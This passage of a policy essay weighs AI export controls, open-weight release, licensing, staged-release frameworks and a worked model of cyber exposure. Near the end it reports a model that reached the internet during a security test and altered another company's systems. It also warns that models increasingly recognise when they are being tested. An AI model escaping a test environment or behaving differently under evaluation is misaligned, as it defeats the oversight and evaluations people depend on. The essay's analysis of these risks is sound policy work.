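On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They cover top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The consultation closed on November 15.

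The draft also exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. Foreign customers could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model on Chinese terms but might not get a copy. A Chinese provider could switch the service off, which would give China the kind of leverage the United States used in June. Unlike the draft, the June order treated remote use of a model as an export.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that China's long support for open weights may be shifting. Catherine Thorbecke is less alarmed in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing is not stopping open releases but is making clear that it can. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025 and the releases have continued. Moonshot published another strong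 model in November. A government whose hospital plans depend on future Chinese weights should still expect the supply to become less reliable, and should choose software that also works with other models.

### Weights without chips

Defenders of open weights often argue that publishing model weights keeps a few companies from controlling AI. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez share this concern but doubt that open weights solve the problem, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and publishing the weights of weaker models leaves the leading laboratories' power largely intact.

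Computing power matters after training too. A company with 64 suitable chips can run one copy of K3, while a company with 64,000 can run a thousand. Both have the same weights, but the second can serve far more customers, test more ideas and put more AI agents to work on its next model. As AI does more of the research, this advantage could grow.

CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that computing power will decide the contest between the United States and China now that their models are close in capability. Cheung and Wang cite leading Chinese founders who think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind. They see releasing open weights as partly a response to this shortage, and say it also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for. IAPP adds that publishing weights lets China leave the cost of running the models to the countries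 that use them.

Open weights spread power over how AI is used, but they do much less to spread power over its direction. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep its records private, refuse a price rise and continue working if a foreign government cuts off a service. But it takes chips to build the next model and decide who gets it. The hospital also gains less if closed models pull far ahead, because its old model is then a poor substitute for the new one.

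### Does licensing protect the public or concentrate control?

About five laboratories led frontier AI before any government had licensed them. A licensing requirement that applied only to those laboratories would therefore exclude few rivals, and it could reduce their power over everyone else by letting officials inspect their models and block dangerous ones. The risk of concentration grows if the law also covers smaller developers or makes open release impossible. A hospital, for example, would then have to rent a model from one of the licensed companies, which could raise its price.

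Licensing also gives power to the state. Officials who review models learn about new capabilities before the public does. If they can also choose the first customers, as they did in June, they can give those capabilities to the police or to friendly companies while critics wait. A licensing office that favours its friends can damage both competition and political freedom, whereas weak antitrust enforcement might leave a company with too much power over customers. The airline example suggests that the regulator should be allowed to judge a model's dangers but not to choose who may compete or buy.

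Even an honest regulator may depend on the companies it regulates for information. Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions with enough money and computing power to do frontier research themselves. Trusted outside researchers could examine models securely, and the institutions could train government advisers who don't work for a laboratory. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for disclosing how their inventions work. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, so the institutions would still need protection from their funders' influence.

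How much concentration is acceptable depends on what a model can do. If it could help someone make a pandemic virus, a few accountable holders are safer than thousands of unknown ones. But requiring a licence for a model that summarises hospital records would protect almost nobody and leave hospitals with fewer suppliers.

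## Can the models be combined as capabilities spread?

A government could apply different rules to different AI systems. It could require a license for models that might help someone make a pandemic virus, but not for a hospital's record-keeping software. It could also change the rules over time, since a capability that only one company's model has today may be available in a free download within months. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a release that Fasano and colleagues describe as ending the defenders' head start.

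### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner named this interval the *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It runs from a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model to its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can use the new model for defence, but much of the work is more ordinary, such as training power company staff, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling masks.

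The buffer ends because a given capability gets cheaper to reproduce, even while the best models get more expensive to train. Suppose training a model with a certain capability costs $1 billion at first, and the cost falls tenfold each year (both numbers are invented). After three years it costs $1 million, which thousands of companies and some criminal gangs could afford.

A government that wants to monitor frontier AI can therefore watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But if it wants to keep one fixed capability from everyone, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to check anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

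Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while. Better forecasts and tests also lengthen it, because defenders can start work before the capability has fully arrived. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is a precursor to this idea. It argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

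### Lasting restriction or resilience?

Toner was replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In 2025 they argued for lasting nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They reasoned that great powers can deter one another, but terrorists are less predictable.

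Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan, governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would protect their model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, though probably not from a superpower. They would also check the identity of users who wanted dangerous capabilities. An international agreement could ban publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. The three doubted that traditional licensing would suit a technology whose best safeguards change every year. They suggested making developers partly liable by default if someone used their models to cause great harm.

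Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposite case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also in 2025. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They argue that restriction relies on a single barrier, so a society that has neglected its other defences is poorly protected if someone leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. Restriction also leaves more products dependent on the same few models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in all of those products.

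Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help no matter how AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence. They support open release more cautiously because it might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that restricting access may help in the short run, though they expect it to gain a few months at most. They say governments keep choosing restriction because a president can impose it on a company with one order, while resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. This is a serious problem for their own proposal, because resilience can't protect anyone if governments keep failing to build it.

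The two sides are closer than they sound. Toner found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, wanted to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time. The disagreement over biology is harder to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that screening DNA orders works whether or not the customer used AI. But screening can miss an order, and one successful attack could be catastrophic. A long restriction seems easier to justify when defenders need years to prepare than when a software update solves the problem.

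### Different rules for different capabilities

A company that hosts its own model can already set different access rules for each of the model's skills. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use the model's strongest hacking tools.

Weights are harder to divide, because anyone who downloads them gets all of the model's capabilities. Researchers are trying to train selected skills into separate modules that a developer could leave out of the published version. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale so far.

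Developers can also open a model in stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American company Thinking Machines, proposes starting with API access for a limited group, then giving the public monitored access, and publishing the weights last, if at all. Along the way, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers. This captures most of the benefits of open weights, and the company can still monitor customers and expel them.

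Thinking Machines wants to choose the most open stage that the evidence supports, but it has not decided what evidence should justify each step. For its Inkling models, it commissioned tests from four outside organisations and retrained copies of them to comply with harmful requests. It published the weights after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. That test is reasonable for one release, but its weakness is that each developer could point to the models already published, as in the clinic example.

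### The open-weight framework

Tse and colleagues set out more detailed rules in November 2026, in a framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It has six stages:

1. *Risk identification*: the developer lists the ways people could misuse the model and the accidents that could happen.
2. *Risk thresholds*: it decides how much risk is unacceptable.
3. *Risk analysis*: it attacks and retrains its own model to find the worst that others could do with it, then compares the result with existing tools.
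4. *Risk evaluation*: it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. *Risk mitigation*: it reduces the danger, mainly before release, for example by filtering the training data.
6. *Risk governance*: it assigns responsibility inside the company and works with the hosting sites and businesses that will handle the model afterwards.

The thresholds depend on four things: where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it could do after retraining, and how much harm society could withstand. A model that is too dangerous to publish in March could therefore be acceptable in December if hospitals had improved their defences in between. Tse and colleagues also want lower thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because developers of open models cannot rely on account checks and filters.

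The zones then determine the decision:

| Decision | What evidence leads to it? | What does the developer do? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish (green) | The risk is broadly acceptable even for copies without safeguards | It publishes the weights and documentation and collects reports of harm |
| Delay (yellow) | The risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards | It releases in stages, or offers an API or vetted access while it considers publishing |
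| Refuse for now (red) | The model crosses a red line, for instance in cyberattacks or biology | It suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Developers judge the four factors together rather than testing each one separately, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. The framework also leaves out loss of control as a risk of open release, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

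Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks, until August 28, because it had become better than planned at finding software flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, the model was slightly better at this than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but worse than both at exploiting them.

Security partners can examine a model in two weeks, but thousands of hospitals can hardly repair their systems in that time. Fasano and colleagues also found that the model's safeguards were still easy to bypass after the delay. When a framework lets developers choose their own zone, its strictness depends on the developer.

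### A safe harbour in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law that would give American laboratories a reason to release capable open-weight models. The leading laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, a laboratory that used it would have to release these open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

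American companies now publish model weights when it suits them, so small businesses cannot plan around the next release. A release schedule would let them plan. If the published models lagged behind the frontier, they would often add little danger, because foreign open models would already have the same capabilities.

A schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators. If businesses expect a model in June, an evaluator who finds a problem in May will face demands to overlook it. The antitrust protection needs narrow limits, since companies allowed to discuss security could be tempted to discuss prices. Z.ai's framework avoids both problems, but it doesn't reward a developer for publishing, and it gives no outside authority the power to stop a developer.

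### A worked timeline

The numbers in this example are invented. A company discovers that its new model can attack the software that lets employees log in from home. In month 0, it gives the model to the software's suppliers, who begin repairs. In month 6, a foreign company publishes an open model with the same skill. Assume no attacker has the skill before then.

Ten thousand organisations use the software, and they install the repairs at different speeds.

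| Who uses the software? | How many? | When are they safe? | How long are they exposed? | Organisation-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 4,000 | Month 2 | 0 months | 0 |
| Medium-sized companies | 3,000 | Month 5 | 0 months | 0 |
| Hospitals and schools | 2,000 | Month 9 | 3 months | 6,000 |
| Organisations with outdated equipment | 1,000 | Month 18 | 12 months | 12,000 |

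If group i has nᵢ members who need pᵢ months to install the repair, and L is the lag before the open model appears, the total exposure is

E = Σ nᵢ × max(0, pᵢ − L)

Here it comes to 18,000 organisation-months, all of it borne by 3,000 organisations. Other lags and patching speeds give different totals:

| Lag | Patching speed | Organisations exposed | Organisation-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | As above | 6,000 | 33,000 |
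| 6 months | As above | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| 12 months | As above | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 months | Twice as fast | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 6 months | Twice as fast | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Doubling the lag to 12 months reduces the exposure to 6,000, but patching twice as fast reduces it to 3,000. Doubling the patching speed always leaves half as much exposure as doubling the lag, because p/2 − L is half of p − 2L.

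The total also depends on which organisations patch faster. It would fall from 18,000 to 9,000 if only those with outdated equipment halved their patching time, but would not change if only the large companies did. Yet large companies are the most likely to get early access to a frontier model.

The lag helps only if defenders use it. If the company had kept its discovery secret, the suppliers would have started work in month 6, and the total would have been 59,000.

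A patch can reveal to attackers the flaw it fixes, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed, so organisations that are slow to install a patch may be in danger as soon as the supplier publishes it. Faster patching also takes people, and Lambert cites a report that cyber emergency responders were already strained after the October disclosures.

Exposure also need not lead to harm. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation, and that defenders have more people and more chips. On this view, the outcome depends mainly on which side adopts the new tools faster. That is a good reason to give defenders access early, but the organisations in the last row of the first table are unlikely to adopt anything quickly.

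### The same model under four systems

Suppose the company operates under each of the four systems in turn. The foreign model still arrives in month 6, and organisations still take as long as before to install repairs once the suppliers have the company's model. The regulator takes two months to review the company's model, and a citizens' assembly takes four. Under permissionless building, the company publishes the weights immediately.

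| System | Who decides? | When does the public get access? | What can they reverse? | Organisation-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The regulator | Month 2, if it approves | The licence and the hosted service | 27,000 |
| Regulated access | The company | Month 0, without the hacking skill | Accounts, filters and the hosted service | 18,000 |
| Participatory oversight | The assembly | Month 4, if it approves | Its rules and the hosted service | 39,000 |
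| Permissionless building | The company | Month 0, with every skill | Nothing that people have downloaded | 59,000 |

Regulated access does best here because defenders start at once and attackers must wait. The other results depend heavily on how each system works. A regulator that let suppliers use the model during its review would also get 18,000, as would an assembly that had set the rules a year earlier and left officials to apply them. Permissionless building allows a company to offer vetted access first but does not require it.

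Publishing the weights might also help small defenders whom the company would never have selected. If doing so let every organisation patch twice as fast, the total under permissionless building would fall to 29,500, which is still higher than under regulated access, but by a much smaller margin.

The systems can therefore be combined. Citizens could decide in advance how much risk should stop a release, and a regulator could check the test results while vetted defenders used the model. The company could publish the weights once the remaining risk was acceptable.

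### What could defeat a combination?

Faster progress would shorten the buffer or make several buffers overlap. In the example, hospitals are exposed for three months after one skill spreads. If a similar skill appeared every six months, they would be exposed half the time, and if one appeared every three months, they would always be exposed. Toner is pessimistic about a world that faces several new threats at once within a few years. Someone could also invent a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new release.

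Foreign developers can also end the protection a publication delay provides. If an American company had to wait 12 months to publish a model and a foreign developer released a comparable one in month 6, attackers would have the foreign model, and for the next six months the rule would mostly keep lawful users from an American alternative. The government could exempt models weaker than the best open one, as the abandoned diffusion rule did, but then the least careful publisher would determine when everyone else could publish.

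Evaluations can also be wrong. The AI Frontiers essay favours openness but accepts that a frontier model's risks may be unfamiliar. Meta made its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 available through an API on July 9, 2026. On August 5 it disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Because Meta hosted the model, it could still restrict or repair it. But Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and Tech Policy Press argues that this version should face the same tests.

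If an evaluator is too cautious, the mistake is easier to correct because the developer can still publish later. That justifies a short delay when the evidence is unclear, but not an indefinite one, because users miss out on more benefits every month.

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the tests after any important change to a model's training, tools or method of release. They warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a repeated test can give the same wrong result.

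Finally, a temporary limit can become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that officials allowed to block dangerous releases will ask for more power as capabilities advance, first over open weights and then over research. The United States relaxed its controls on encryption only after years of lawsuits and political pressure.

An expiry date on the limit would help, especially if the government had to publish new evidence to renew it. The government could count the organisations that still lacked the repair and check whether attackers could already get the skill elsewhere. In the example, a six-month limit would expire on the day the foreign model appeared, with 3,000 organisations still unprotected. Renewing the limit would do little for these organisations, because attackers could download the foreign model. The organisations would need money and technicians to finish the repairs.
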